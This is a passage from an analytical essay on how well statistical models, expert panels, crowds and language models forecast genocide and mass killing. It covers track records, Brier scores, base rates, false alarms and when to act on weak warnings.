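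| Record | Countries with an event | On the list | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC | On the list, events first dated 2013–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN warnings | 13 | 5 | 38% | 92% | 0.86 | 3 of 9 |
| Genocide Watch | 9 | 4 | 44% | 92% | 0.81 | 0 of 3 |
| Task Force | 2 | 1 | 50% | 90% | 0.96 | 1 of 2 |

These results are respectable for such rare events, since a random list of 15 out of 142 countries would have caught about 11% of them. Goldsmith and Butcher are proudest of the forecast for the Central African Republic, which the project ranked first using data that ended in 2010. The International Crisis Group did not signal serious concern about that country until after a coup in 2013.

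The last column is less encouraging. The project published its list for 2011–15 in August 2012, more than a year and a half into the period. All four of its successes on Genocide Watch's record date from 2011, as do the first UN warnings about Libya and Syria. The model used no data from after 2010, but its builders knew about these events when they released the list. For events from 2013 onward, all of which came after publication, the list included a third of the countries that received their first UN warning and none of Genocide Watch's three onsets. Three onsets are far too few to show that the model is bad, but there is little evidence from events after publication that it is good.

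The AUC of 0.96 also deserves caution because it depends on just two countries. The Central African Republic ranked first, and Iraq was outside the top 15. Even if Iraq ranked 16th, the published ranking would give an AUC of at most 0.95, so the 0.96 figure probably comes from slightly different scores or cases.

Goldsmith and Butcher compared the Atrocity Forecasting Project's performance with that of annual lists from Harff and the political scientist Ted Robert Gurr, which named 17 to 20 countries each. Across the lists for 2011, 2013 and 2015, 7 of Harff and Gurr's 57 entries received a UN warning in the same year, compared with 8 of the project's 45. The article reports a higher share for Harff and Gurr because it adds up their false alarms incorrectly. If both 2011 lists count as five-year forecasts, Harff and Gurr's list included 4 of the 13 countries that received UN warnings (a sensitivity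 of 31%) and the project's included 5 (38%). The article also gives "true-positive rates" of 20% and 33% for this comparison, but those figures are precision, the share of countries on each list that received warnings. Goldsmith and Butcher found no statistically significant difference between the two projects.

Countries that are all in danger are hard to rank against each other. Harff and Gurr supplied a revised 2011 list of 20 countries in upheaval, using a newer method that they preferred. Within this group, the two projects' rankings had AUCs of 0.43 and 0.40 for Genocide Watch's onsets, slightly worse than guessing, and 0.73 and 0.68 for UN warnings. Much of a high worldwide AUC therefore comes from easy comparisons between dangerous countries and stable ones, which officials could make without a model. Only eight of the 20 countries were also on Harff and Gurr's original list for the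 same year. Since the same experts' list can change this much with the method, a country's presence on any one list is fairly weak evidence.

Goldsmith and Butcher expected their forecasts for 2016–20 to perform similarly or even better, because they had more complete data and had extended the training period back to 1955. They listed South Sudan, Sudan, Iraq, Nigeria, Yemen, Syria, Afghanistan, Somalia, Russia, Libya, Mali, the Central African Republic, Pakistan, Egypt and Algeria. They wrote that if genocidal killing occurred by 2020, it would very probably be in at least one of these countries.

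The 2016–20 list seems to have done badly. Four of the killings that the Early Warning Project reported as still under way at the end of 2021 or 2023 began in 2016–20, in Myanmar, the Philippines, Burkina Faso and Ethiopia, and none of these countries was on the list. The project's definition differs from the list's, and the Philippine antidrug campaign might not count as genocide or politicide because its victims were neither a communal nor a political group. The killing of the Rohingya in Myanmar meets both definitions, so it is a clear miss. Myanmar had ranked sixth on the 2011–15 list and dropped off just before the killing started.

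The updated model seems to have gone wrong because its list had shifted largely toward countries where violence had recently broken out. Ten of the 15 countries were not on the earlier list, and seven of those ten had suffered an onset or received a UN warning between 2011 and 2015. Recent violence is a sensible guide to where killing may continue or return, but it is less help in predicting where it will begin next.

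### The Early Warning Project's model

The Early Warning Project began with the average of the three models described earlier. *A New Statistical Approach to Assessing Risks of State-Led Mass Killing* (2014) reports that the model of threatened rulers had only two inputs, which were forecasts of the chances of a civil war and of a coup attempt. The machine-learning model was a random forest, which builds many decision trees, each from a random part of the data, and combines their answers. Averaging models based on different ideas tends to help because their errors partly cancel out.

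The project now uses a single logistic regression with about 30 variables, including population, infant mortality, recent coup attempts, battle deaths, bans on political parties, censorship and the share of the population that faces discrimination. With so many variables and so few mass killings, ordinary logistic regression would overfit. It would give large weights to patterns that preceded a few past killings by chance and don't predict future ones.

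The project limits this problem with a method called the elastic net, which penalizes large weights. Instead of looking only for the best fit, the computer minimizes the following total:

misfit + λ × [α × Σ|*b*| + ((1 − α)/2) × Σ*b*²]

The misfit measures how far the model's probabilities are from what happened. The rest is the penalty, and λ sets its size. A variable gets a large weight only if that weight reduces the misfit by more than it increases the penalty. The absolute-value part of the penalty can reduce a weak variable's weight to zero, which removes it from the model. The squared part spreads weight across variables that overlap, such as censorship and limits on free discussion, so that the model does not rely on one of them arbitrarily. α, which is between 0 and 1, sets the balance between these two effects.

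The model's weights describe correlations, and the Early Warning Project warns against treating them as causes. For example, the model assigns higher risk to countries that have not accepted a UN procedure for individual human rights complaints, but persuading a government to accept it would not necessarily prevent a massacre.

In the project's out-of-sample test, the top 30 countries included about two-thirds of those that had a new mass killing, compared with about 18% for 30 countries chosen at random. This test is much closer to real forecasting than Harff's original one, but it may still somewhat overstate accuracy, because researchers testing a model on past years can use data that has since been corrected, including backdated onsets like Burkina Faso's. Forecasters in those years didn't have those corrections.

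The project's published lists are a better test, although there are few onsets to check them against. Its clearest successes, described earlier, are the forecasts for Myanmar before the killings of 2016 and 2021. Another annual ranking put Sudan first and Myanmar third, according to The Independent's *Global risk of genocide hits 10-year high*.

Changes to the record have made some of the Early Warning Project's early successes less certain. The project's 2015 article in The Monkey Cage, *A new project wants to forecast mass killings before they happen*, reported that Egypt, Nigeria and South Sudan had all ranked among the highest-risk countries before their recent state-led mass killings. The project's current record supports this for Egypt and South Sudan, where it dates the killings from 2013. But it now dates the Nigerian state's killing of suspected Boko Haram supporters from 2009, before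 the project existed. The project's researchers also saw no clear onset anywhere in 2014, but its *State of the World* (2022) lists one, a mass killing of Sunnis by the Iraqi state.

The forecast for 2018 and 2019 was less successful. The Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for Mass Killings 2018–19* (2018) ranked the Democratic Republic of the Congo first, with about a one in four chance of a new mass killing. The rest of the top ten were Afghanistan, Egypt, South Sudan, Pakistan, Yemen, Angola, Turkey, Sudan and Somalia. The project's later reports show no new mass killing in any of the ten during those two years. The only one they show starting in that period was in Burkina Faso, which was outside the top ten.

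The estimates may still have been right despite this result. Eight countries had risks above 10%, and the country in 11th place had a risk of 9%. If those figures were correct and onsets in different countries were independent, there was up to a 30% chance that none of the top ten would have a new mass killing. The global forecast looks more doubtful. An average risk of between 2% and 3% across 162 countries implies three to five onsets, but the project has recorded one. Onsets are so rare that it would take many more such lists to tell whether the estimates were wrong or the outcome was due to chance.

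The rankings also change slowly. Of the ten countries ranked highest for 2018–19, all but Egypt and South Sudan were still on the Early Warning Project's list of 30 for 2025–26. This is reasonable for a model that relies heavily on population, poverty and history, but officials who already worried about Sudan and Pakistan in 2018 learn little from seeing them again. The list is most informative when a country moves sharply or when its rank surprises people who know it well.

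### VIEWS and the difference between old and new wars

VIEWS forecasts deaths in armed conflict month by month, up to three years ahead. It uses machine learning and a large dataset on past violence, politics, economic conditions and climate. Its main forecasts cover fighting in which at least one side is a government, so they don't cover genocide or deliberate attacks on civilians.

PRIO (2025) reports that VIEWS correctly named six of the ten deadliest countries in 2023 and seven of the ten in 2024. The most violent countries in one year are often among the most violent in the next, so a fair test would compare VIEWS with a forecaster who simply repeated the previous year's list. PRIO gives no such comparison. The VIEWS top ten for 2026 is Ukraine, Palestine/Israel, Sudan, Pakistan, Nigeria, Ethiopia, Somalia, Syria, Yemen and Burkina Faso. All ten were already suffering large-scale violence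 by the end of 2023, so the list could prove entirely correct even if VIEWS cannot predict new wars.

In long-running wars, the useful part of the forecast is the number of deaths, which VIEWS tends to underestimate. It projected 28,300 deaths in Ukraine in 2026, although the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which counts deaths in armed conflict, had already recorded 59,600 during 2025. For Sudan it projected 4,300, against about 7,200 recorded so far in 2025. This is partly because the headline figure is an average over many possible futures, including some in which the war ends. If a war had an even chance of killing 60,000 people or ending at once, the average would be 30,000, which is far from either outcome. Someone planning for refugees or famine would also need to know how likely the worst cases are.

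VIEWS responds quickly to events. Its projection for Sudan more than doubled within a month as fighting intensified, while the Early Warning Project's yearly ranking would have taken much longer to change. A jump like that in a country at war can help relief organizations decide where to send supplies, but it does not show whether VIEWS can warn about a country still at peace, which matters more for preventing genocide.

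### Why accuracy fades

Even a model that passes an out-of-sample test may become less accurate afterward. In *The Future Is a Moving Target*, Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2020) re-examined a leading model of political instability from the Task Force's work. They found that it was most accurate in 1995–2004, the years its builders had used to validate it, and performed relatively poorly in more recent years. One possible reason is that researchers try many models, and the one that becomes well known is likely to have done unusually well in the test years, partly by luck. The causes of instability may also have changed.

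In Hazlett's model, with the other factors held at their averages, the chance that genocide would begin in a given year of upheaval fell from about 3% in the mid-1970s to under 0.5% in the 2000s. No other factor in the model made as much difference. A forecaster who applied the 1970s base rate 30 years later would have overestimated the danger about sixfold, even with accurate data on every country's politics. Forecasters can add a time trend to the model, as both Hazlett and the Atrocity Forecasting Project did, but they must then guess whether the trend will continue. The decline may not have continued, since the number of mass killings under way at the end of 2023 was the highest in 20 years.

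Relationships between variables can also reverse. In the Early Warning Project's 2018 model, an ongoing mass killing lowered a country's estimated risk of a new one, because countries had rarely experienced two at once. The project counted four mass killings that began between 2019 and 2023, and three of them were in countries that already had one: Ethiopia, Myanmar and Sudan. Myanmar became the first country on record with three at the same time.

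The project revises its model about every five years, which helps it stay current. In 2018, limits on men's freedom of movement and a form of government that mixed democracy with autocracy were among the main reasons for the high rankings of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Afghanistan and Egypt, but neither variable is an input for 2025–26. Such revisions make it harder to build a track record. The project says that its estimates for 2014 to 2016 should not be compared with later ones, so it made its best-known successful forecast, the warning about the Rohingya, with a model it no longer uses.

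## Expert and crowd forecasts

People can use information before it appears in a statistical model's data. A country specialist who hears that a government is arming militias can raise their risk estimate the same day. But specialists are often bad at turning what they know into probabilities.

### How well experts judge probabilities

Over 20 years, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected 27,000 probability judgments from experts about politics and economics in 55 countries, and he published the results in 2005. *Expert Judgment in Early Warnings of Mass Violence* (Tetlock, 2011), presented at a seminar on genocide, applied those results to atrocities. Events that experts called 90% likely happened about 68% of the time, and those they called 10% likely happened about 30% of the time. The study found that 35% of the experts did no better than random guessing and 60% did no better than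 simple rules that extrapolate from the past.

Experts are especially poor at judging rare or high-stakes events, and mass killing is both. According to Tetlock, this is because they often mix up facts and values, and exaggerate the chance of things they want other people to worry about. They also get little practice, because the events are rare. Weather forecasters, one of the few well-calibrated professions, find out every day whether it rained, while a specialist on one country may never see a mass killing begin there.

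These errors could make a forecast of mass killing too low or too high. Experts will give too few warnings if events they call 10% likely happen 30% of the time, but too many if they inflate the risks they care about. The 2005 figures average over thousands of ordinary political questions, so they can't show which error is larger for atrocities.

Tetlock proposed dividing the work. "Content" specialists, who know the country, would supply the raw material, and "process" specialists, who know how to combine probabilities, would produce the forecast. A content specialist might be asked which past situations the current one resembles, which gives a starting probability, and what news would change a reasonable observer's mind. For each such signpost, the specialist would estimate how much likelier it is if a country is heading for mass killing than if it isn't. The process specialist would then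 apply Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the signpost if killing is coming ÷ chance of it if not)

Suppose that mass killing followed in 5% of similar past situations, or odds of 1 to 19. The government then starts arming militias, which a specialist thinks is six times as likely before a mass killing as otherwise. The odds become 6 to 19, or a probability of 24%. If the government also starts training the militias, multiplying again by the full ratio for training would overstate the risk, because governments that arm militias usually train them too. Tetlock therefore recommended software that accounts for such overlaps.

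This procedure prevents arithmetic errors, but an expert still has to supply the number six and may exaggerate it for the same reasons as before. Tetlock expected only modest improvements.

### How the Early Warning Project asks people

The project's simplest method is a survey that it has run in December, about the following year. Respondents repeatedly choose which of two countries is more likely to have a new mass killing, without having to state a probability. A statistical model turns these choices into a score for each country, which is the estimated chance that it is at greater risk than another randomly chosen country. A country with a score of 90 is therefore near the top of the list, but its actual risk might be only 3%.

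According to the Early Warning Project's *Relative Risks of State-Led Mass Killing Onset in 2014*, the December 2013 survey drew 4,929 votes in 147 sessions. A list of 160 countries has 12,720 pairs, so most pairs in a survey of that size would get no votes, and the model has to infer their results from votes on other pairs. Voting was anonymous, and the organizers know that some people, including one organizer, voted in more than one session. They also suspected that respondents had confused the risk of a new mass killing with the existence of an ongoing one. Seven countries, including Syria and Sudan, already had state-led mass killings under way.

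Around the same time, the project started an invitation-only pool of experts to estimate the probability of events such as a new mass killing beginning in Yemen before 2016. Appel's *An Atrocity Early Warning System* quotes the project's Jay Ulfelder describing a pool of nearly 100 people in May 2014, whose answers the project averaged each day. Members chose which questions to answer. They could see the current average, argue with one another and change their forecasts when news broke. This exchange helps information spread but makes the forecasts less independent, because members who know little about a country can copy the average.

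The expert pool had one early success. Ulfelder told The Monkey Cage that early in 2014 the pool's members had named Iraq and Myanmar as two of the most likely places for a new mass killing. The project thought at the time that both countries had come close to a mass killing but had not had one. It has since added Iraq to its record of mass killings for 2014.

Every quarter from April 2017, the project also asked the public on Good Judgment Open whether an armed group would systematically kill at least 1,000 civilians in a given high-risk country over the next 12 months. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Wisdom of the Crowds Tackles Atrocity Risk* (2017) reports that 317 participants had made 7,025 forecasts on 16 countries by September.

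The Early Warning Project's *About Crowd Forecasting* justifies the public pool on the grounds that larger and more diverse groups tend to forecast better and that experts do no better than the public. Ulfelder has been more cautious. Campbell (2015) recounts how a cousin of Ulfelder's asked people online to guess how many films the cousin had seen in theaters over 13 years. The crowd guessed badly, and Ulfelder concluded that crowds "aren't magic" when their members know little about the subject. Crowds may have the same problem when forecasting events in a remote district that journalists can't enter.

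### The Ethiopia question

In February 2016, the project asked whether a new mass killing would begin in Ethiopia before the end of the year. Security forces had killed more than 140 people the previous December during protests over city development plans. Good Judgment Open's *Will there be a new episode of mass killing in Ethiopia* (2016) records 1,352 forecasts from 283 people and a final crowd forecast of 5%, but a new mass killing did begin that year.

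The crowd's Brier score was (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025, close to the worst possible score of 1. Good Judgment Open adds the squared error for the "no" answer, which doubles the score to 1.805 on a scale that runs to 2. A forecast of the worldwide base rate, 1.4%, would have scored slightly worse, at 0.972 on the 0-to-1 scale.

Calibration is a property of many forecasts, so this doesn't show that the crowd was badly calibrated. If 20 countries each have a 5% risk, a mass killing should begin in about one of them. The forecast for that country will score 0.9025 even though all 20 forecasts were right. The average score would be 0.0475, and no other set of forecasts would have a better expected score without more information about which country it would be.

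The timing of the forecast is harder to excuse. The crowd was still at 5% when the question closed on November 30, after nearly all the killing had happened. The Early Warning Project counted just over 1,000 civilian deaths between December 2015 and November 2016, and security forces killed an estimated 321 people in two weeks of October alone. By the end, the forecasters were mostly guessing whether the project would count violence they could already read about. The project called the decision "a very close call", so the forecasters had some reason for doubt.

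A few of them guessed correctly. Good Judgment Open also publishes relative scores, which subtract the crowd's typical score from each forecaster's own. The best five forecasters beat the crowd by 1.51 to 1.61 points. The worst possible score is 2, so these five must have given "yes" a chance of more than 50% on average. We can't tell from one question whether they understood Ethiopia better than the others or just tend to give high probabilities.

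### Other questions about mass killing

Good Judgment Open asked the same question in 2016 about Turkey, Pakistan, Bangladesh, Libya and Mali. The table compares the final crowd forecasts with each country's place in the project's 2015 statistical ranking.

| Country | Forecasters | Place in the statistical ranking | Final crowd forecast | New mass killing in 2016? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | 283 | 12th | 5% | Yes |
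| Turkey | 343 | Top 31 | 3% | No |
| Pakistan | 195 | Top 10 | 0% | No |
| Bangladesh | 153 | Top 15 | 0% | No |
| Libya | 142 | 24th | 0% | No |
| Mali | 112 | 13th | 0% | No |

The zeros are weak evidence of forecasting skill because these five questions closed on December 31, when almost no time was left for anything to happen. The crowd gave higher probabilities earlier. For Pakistan, the relative scores imply that the typical forecast was at least 13% on some days.

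The later questions about Mali are a fairer test, because forecasting stopped after three months of each 12-month period. The final forecasts were 1% for the year from April 2017, 2% for the year from July 2017, 3% for the year from October 2017 and 10% for the year from October 2018. All four questions resolved as "no". The 2017 periods overlap heavily, so these are closer to two independent results than to four. Participation also fell. Only 29 people forecast on the last question, making 57 forecasts in total, so the rise to 10% may reflect a few people's views as much as events in Mali.

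The ten forecasts together imply 0.24 mass killings, and there was one. If all ten probabilities were right, the chance of at least one mass killing would be about 22%, so the result is only mildly surprising. The crowd's average Brier score is 0.0915. Someone who had answered 7% every time, which is roughly how often a country on the Early Warning Project's high-risk list has a new mass killing, would have scored 0.0909, but the difference is far too small to be meaningful. Ethiopia accounts for almost 99% of the crowd's total Brier score, so the result depends almost entirely on one borderline decision about that country.

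The quarterly questions from 2017 produced more "yes" answers. In the rounds beginning in April, July and October, the project asked about 17 countries each time and resolved seven of the 51 questions as "yes". That rate is about ten times the base rate for new mass killings, but the Early Warning Project's *Good Judgment Opinion Pool 2017-18 Examples* (2017) shows that the questions also counted killing campaigns already under way. All seven "yes" answers concerned Iraq, Myanmar, South Sudan or the Philippines, where, according to the project's records, mass killings had begun before April 2017. Forecasters could therefore have done well by naming countries with known killings, which is much easier than predicting where new ones will start.

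Forecasters also had to predict how the project's staff would classify deaths. Zapata explains in *GJO Closing July 1 2017-June 30 2018* that the Philippines passed the threshold with 1,032 deaths after staff added together killings by police, soldiers and vigilantes, which they judged to be working together. In Nigeria, armed members of the Fulani ethnic group killed 1,401 civilians in the same period, but that question resolved as "no" because the experts the project consulted saw many local conflicts and no coordinated campaign. One quarter later, Good Judgment Open put the Philippine total at about 850, and the answer changed to "no" although the campaign there was continuing.

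In Afghanistan, the UN's figures implied that the Taliban killed 1,443 civilians in 2017. Good Judgment Open still resolved the question as "no" because some of the victims may have died in attacks on military targets. A forecaster could have predicted the violence in all these countries accurately and still received a poor score.

### Crowds and models on the same countries

In 2016, the crowd did slightly better than the statistical model at ordering the six countries in the table. The crowd put Ethiopia first, while the model ranked Pakistan above Ethiopia. This is weak evidence, and the crowd had an advantage in the comparison. Its final forecasts drew on news up to the last day, whereas the model's ranking came out in September 2015. The model also covered only killing by governments, while the questions included killing by rebels.

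The two forecasts were also not independent, because the text of each question told forecasters where the country stood in the statistical ranking. They presumably started from that ranking and adjusted, so the results can't show how well a crowd would do without a model. The project also chose countries it already considered high-risk, so these questions don't test whether a crowd can spot danger in a country that the model missed. The December survey avoids this problem because it isn't limited to a short list of countries.

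Myanmar in 2017 shows that the crowd can update quickly, which is its main advantage, and still be late. The army began its attacks on the Rohingya on August 25. Six days later, the crowd's estimate of the chance of mass killing in Myanmar was still 8%. By September 18 it had risen to 55%, far above Iraq and Nigeria, which were next at 10%. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières later estimated that at least 6,700 Rohingya died violently between August 25 and September 24. Most of that month had passed by the time the crowd judged mass killing more likely than not.

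The Early Warning Project's rankings and its staff's April 2017 warning gave more notice than the crowd forecasts did. The crowd had access to both but kept its probability low until after the attacks began.

The Early Warning Project has never merged its human and statistical forecasts into one number, and it has treated disagreement between them as a reason to investigate. Its *Statistical Risk Assessment 2025-26* tells users to ask what explains any gap between the statistical results and experts' expectations. The explanation might be a coup after the data ended, or an expert's overconfidence in a familiar government. The project has paused its public forecasting pool while it analyzes the forecasts.

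### Trained forecasters

Forecasters on Good Judgment Open are mostly volunteers of unknown skill. Better evidence for human forecasting comes from a tournament that the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a research agency of the US intelligence community, started in 2011. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) describes how five research teams competed to produce the most accurate probabilities, measured by Brier scores. Each team could recruit and train forecasters and combine their answers as it liked.

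Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won by a wide margin. It trained forecasters in probability, had them work in groups and moved the most accurate into elite teams of "superforecasters". It also used an algorithm to combine the forecasts, giving more weight to people with good records. The Early Warning Project's *Public Opinion Pool* reports that Tetlock's team beat professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified information.

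Intelligence analysts often express risk in words that cover a range of probabilities, such as "very unlikely" for anything from 5% to 20%. When researchers rounded the tournament's numerical forecasts to fit such categories, the forecasts became less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *When It Comes to Forecasting, Put a Number On It*, precision helped most at very low probabilities, where forecasters could reliably tell a 2% chance from a 5% chance. Most estimates of the risk of mass killing are very low, so a warning system that reports only "low", "medium" and "high" risk probably discards useful information.

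The tournament's questions, however, were unlike questions about genocide. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *What Makes Good Forecasters* describes 199 questions over two nine-month tournaments. Forecasters learned within months whether they had been right, and enough of the events happened for the organizers to identify the best forecasters, which isn't possible with mass killings because they are too rare.

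Suppose that 17 countries each have a true risk of 5% a year, and that one forecaster says 5% for every country while another says 2%. The better forecaster's Brier score will be lower by an average of only 0.0009 per question, and chance variation will usually be larger than that. The expected gap would reach twice its standard error, a common standard for ruling out luck, only after about 840 independent questions, or about 50 years at 17 questions a year. An organization that wants skilled forecasters of mass killing therefore has to choose them by how well they forecast more common events and hope that the skill carries over.

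Skill in forecasting tournaments may carry over only partly to forecasting mass killing. Much of that skill consists of following the news closely and steadily lowering a probability as a deadline approaches. This would have helped with the 2016 questions on Libya and Bangladesh, but it is less obviously useful for judging whether a government that has persecuted a minority for decades will decide to start killing its members on a large scale.

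The algorithm could also do harm. Good Judgment's best method "extremized" the crowd's forecast, moving it further from 50%, because individuals who each hold part of the evidence tend to be too cautious. One simple way to do this is to square the odds, which would turn a forecast of 5% into 0.3%. This helps if the forecasters lean toward "no" for different and valid reasons, but it makes the error worse if they are all missing the same danger.

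Whether trained generalists beat specialists is also less settled than the Early Warning Project's publicity suggests. Tetlock's figures show only that about a third of experts failed to beat blind guessing, but the Museum's article on crowds cites him for the claim that experts do worse than guessing. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of the evidence, describes another tournament in which one team's relative Brier score was four times better than that of the team labeled "top forecasters", so the label doesn't guarantee skill. Tetlock's original proposal didn't depend on which group forecasts better, since it used specialists for their knowledge and generalists for the arithmetic.

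### Language models

Language models could remove the shortage of forecasters. A model can produce a forecast for every country every day, so nobody needs to choose 17 countries in advance or keep volunteers interested for years.

Language models forecast poorly in early tests. In a public tournament between July and October 2023, with 843 human participants, OpenAI's GPT-4 was significantly less accurate than the median human forecast. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of answering 50% to every question. For mass killing, answering 50% every time would give a Brier score of 0.25, compared with about 0.014 for always forecasting the base rate. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) found that language models did worse than both superforecasters and people with little or no forecasting experience, even when the models could retrieve news articles and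 were given the forecasts of a human crowd.

Developers have since replaced those models with far more capable ones, so the 2023 and 2024 results are a baseline and don't show what current models can do. Current models are also hard to test on atrocity forecasting. Researchers can't simply use past decades, as they would with a statistical model, because a model trained on accounts of the killing of the Rohingya can't be fairly tested on Myanmar in 2017. They have to use events that happened after the model's training data ended. About two new mass killings begin each year, so developers will probably have replaced a model several times before anyone has enough cases to judge it.

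## Base rates, thresholds and false alarms

Mass killings are so rare that a forecaster who catches most of them will still be wrong about most of the countries they flag. Better models and experts reduce this problem, but only a nearly perfect forecaster could avoid it.

### From accuracy to precision

Let *b* be the base rate, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity. Of all the countries a forecaster watches, a share *b* will have the event, and the forecaster flags a share *s* of those. That gives *bs* hits per country watched. The other countries make up a share 1 − *b*, and the forecaster wrongly flags a share 1 − *c* of them. Precision is hits divided by everything flagged:

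precision = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *c*))

By Bayes' rule, a flag multiplies the odds of the event by *s*/(1 − *c*).

Ulfelder gives an example in which civil war breaks out in five of 150 countries each year. A model with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, which Ulfelder considered the state of the art for political instability in 2011, flags four of the five countries that are heading for war and 29 of the 145 that are not. Of the 33 flagged countries, four (12%) will have a war, and the fifth war will break out in one of the 117 countries classified as low-risk.

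Ulfelder then raises the accuracy to 95%, a level he did not expect to see in his lifetime. The list shrinks to 12 countries and, after rounding, includes all five that have wars. The other seven are false alarms, and the official still can't tell which ones they are.

Most of that improvement comes from specificity. If the first model caught all five wars but its specificity stayed at 80%, it would flag 34 countries and its precision would rise only from 12% to 15%. If instead its sensitivity stayed at 80% and its specificity rose to 95%, it would flag about 11 countries and its precision would be 36%. There are 29 peaceful countries for every country heading for war, so a small change in specificity adds or removes many false alarms.

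The forecaster can also shorten the list by raising the threshold, but then the model will miss more wars. Ulfelder quotes the statistician Kaiser Fung, who points out that changing a detection system's settings only "redistribute[s] errors" between false alarms and misses.

The Early Warning Project's figures give a similar result for mass killing. With 168 countries and a base rate of 1.4%, an average year has 2.4 onsets. About two-thirds of them, or 1.6, occur in the 30 highest-ranked countries. In a typical year, the list contains one or two hits and 28 or 29 false alarms, a precision of about 5%. (The example in the first section gave 7% because it assumed a year with three onsets.) The remaining 0.8 onsets occur in the other 138 countries, so a country on the list is about nine times as likely to have a new mass killing as a country off it.

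A flag from this model multiplies the odds of a mass killing by 3.9, almost the same as the factor of 4 in Ulfelder's 80% example. The model's precision is less than half that in the example because mass killings are less than half as common as the example's civil wars.

Even 5% may be too high, because the project's average estimate of 1.6% over two years implies fewer onsets than the historical rate. The project says its model predicts "a similar number" of new episodes to the historical average, but it is comparing a two-year figure with a one-year figure. If the lower total is right and the list still catches two-thirds of onsets, its precision is about 3% a year.

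Goldsmith and Butcher report base rates for several kinds of political crisis. The following table shows the formula's results for three of them, as well as for mass killing and for an event with a yearly chance of one in a thousand.

| Event | Chance per year | Precision at 80% sensitivity and specificity | Precision at 95% sensitivity and specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coup attempt | 6.2% | 21% | 56% |
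| Civil war | 1.8% | 7% | 26% |
| Mass killing | 1.4% | 5% | 21% |
| Genocide or politicide | 0.5% | 2% | 9% |
| One-in-a-thousand event | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.9% |

The first four rows give the chance for a single country. The last could describe a catastrophe with a one in a thousand chance of happening anywhere in the world in a given year. Suppose a forecaster makes one yes-or-no forecast about it each year, with 80% sensitivity and specificity. Over 1,000 years, the forecaster would raise about 200 false alarms and, on average, 0.8 correct ones. At 95% for both, there would be about 50 false alarms.

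For half of the warnings to be right, a forecaster with 80% sensitivity could raise a false alarm in only about one of every 1,250 quiet years. Nobody could confirm from experience that a forecaster was that good. For an event with no past cases, the base rate is also a guess. Precision is almost proportional to the base rate at these low levels, so if the true base rate is a tenth of what the forecaster assumed, precision will also be about a tenth of what they expected.

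### When to act on a weak warning

A warning that will probably turn out to be wrong can still be worth acting on. Suppose a preventive step costs *C*, and that if the event is coming, the step will avert an expected loss of *L*. If the probability of the event is *p*, the expected benefit is *p* × *L*. The step is worth taking when this exceeds the cost, which means when:

*p* > *C* / *L*

*L* is the loss the step would avert, which may be far less than the total loss. A step with a one-in-ten chance of preventing a massacre averts, on average, a tenth of the loss.

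The following figures are invented. Suppose officials consider preventing a mass killing to be worth $10 billion, and can choose among three steps.

| Step | Cost | Share of the loss averted | Expected loss averted | Worth taking if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring and contingency plans | $1 million | 1% | $100 million | 1% |
| Mediation and help for threatened groups | $50 million | 5% | $500 million | 10% |
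| A peacekeeping force | $1 billion | 50% | $5 billion | 20% |

When officials know only that a country is on the Early Warning Project's list, they can put its risk at about 5%, which justifies monitoring and planning but neither of the other steps. Monitoring all 30 countries would cost $30 million and avert an expected $157 million in losses, because on average 1.6 of them are really in danger. Sending peacekeepers to all 30 would cost $30 billion and avert less than $8 billion in expected losses. The Wire reports India's risk as 7.5% by the end of 2026, which would also justify monitoring but not the more expensive steps.

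The Democratic Republic of the Congo's estimated risk of about 25% in 2018 would have justified all three steps. The project recorded no new mass killing there in the next two years, so peacekeepers would have had none to prevent. Sending them would still have been justified if the estimate was accurate, because a government that follows the rule at 25% should expect to act unnecessarily three times out of four.

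The rule also shows a weakness of flagging a fixed number of countries. The list includes 30 countries whether the year is calm or dangerous, and it puts Chad, which ranked first in the 2024–25 assessment, in the same category as the country ranked 30th. This does little harm if officials use the list only to decide where to take modest steps. The project asks them to consider whether each listed country is getting enough attention, and the Early Warning Project's *About the Statistical Risk Assessment* presents the results as a starting point for analysis. Anyone considering a major step should look at a country's probability rather than its rank.

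The project also recommends detailed country studies, mainly for countries near the top of the ranking because the studies take a lot of work. Six examples it gives, from Zimbabwe in 2016 to Uganda in 2024, average fewer than one a year. A second look like this can make a weak warning much stronger. If analysts studied all 30 countries and judged them with 80% sensitivity and specificity, they would keep about seven on the list, with an average risk of 18%, which is high enough to justify mediation in the example above. However, the two stages together would catch only 53% of mass killings instead of 67%. The gain would be smaller in practice, because the analysts would rely on many of the same facts as the model and so repeat some of its mistakes.

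Ulfelder argues that the value of early warning depends on how much prevention costs and how well it works. If prevention never works, or costs as much as responding to a crisis after it starts, governments can simply react without forecasts. But if waiting is very costly, or if prevention is fairly cheap and sometimes works, even an imprecise forecast is useful. Ulfelder thinks mass killing fits the second case. A forecast can also help where prevention is impossible, by persuading officials to prepare for something they had dismissed.

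The rule can use lives as the unit instead of money. This matters because some people will object to putting a price on a massacre, and Ulfelder himself contrasts mass murder with natural disasters, where officials can weigh the cost of repairs against the cost of engineering. If the funds for a step could save ten lives elsewhere, and the step would save an average of 1,000 lives in a country where a mass killing is coming, the threshold is again 1%. Governments with limited budgets make this comparison at least implicitly.

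Estimating *C* and *L* is harder. *C* includes government spending and everything people give up by responding. For example, every air-raid alarm in Ukraine makes it harder for the economy to function, according to a study by researchers at Bocconi University and the National Bank of Ukraine, described in Euromaidan Press' *What does a Russian air raid alarm cost Ukraine's economy?* *C* also includes the risk that a response, such as sending a peacekeeping force, can make a conflict worse. *L* depends on how well prevention works, which is even less certain than the probability of the event.

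A warning with 80% accuracy raises the probability of the one-in-a-thousand event from 0.1% to 0.4%. With a loss of $10 billion, a 0.4% probability doesn't justify even the $1 million step. If the loss were $1 trillion, every threshold in the table would be 100 times lower. The cheapest step would then be worth taking every year, because its threshold of 0.01% is below the 0.025% risk that remains in a year without a warning. The most expensive step, with a threshold of 0.2%, would be worth taking only after a warning. The forecast is useful only for deciding on steps with thresholds between 0.025% and 0.4%.

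### Whether false alarms destroy trust

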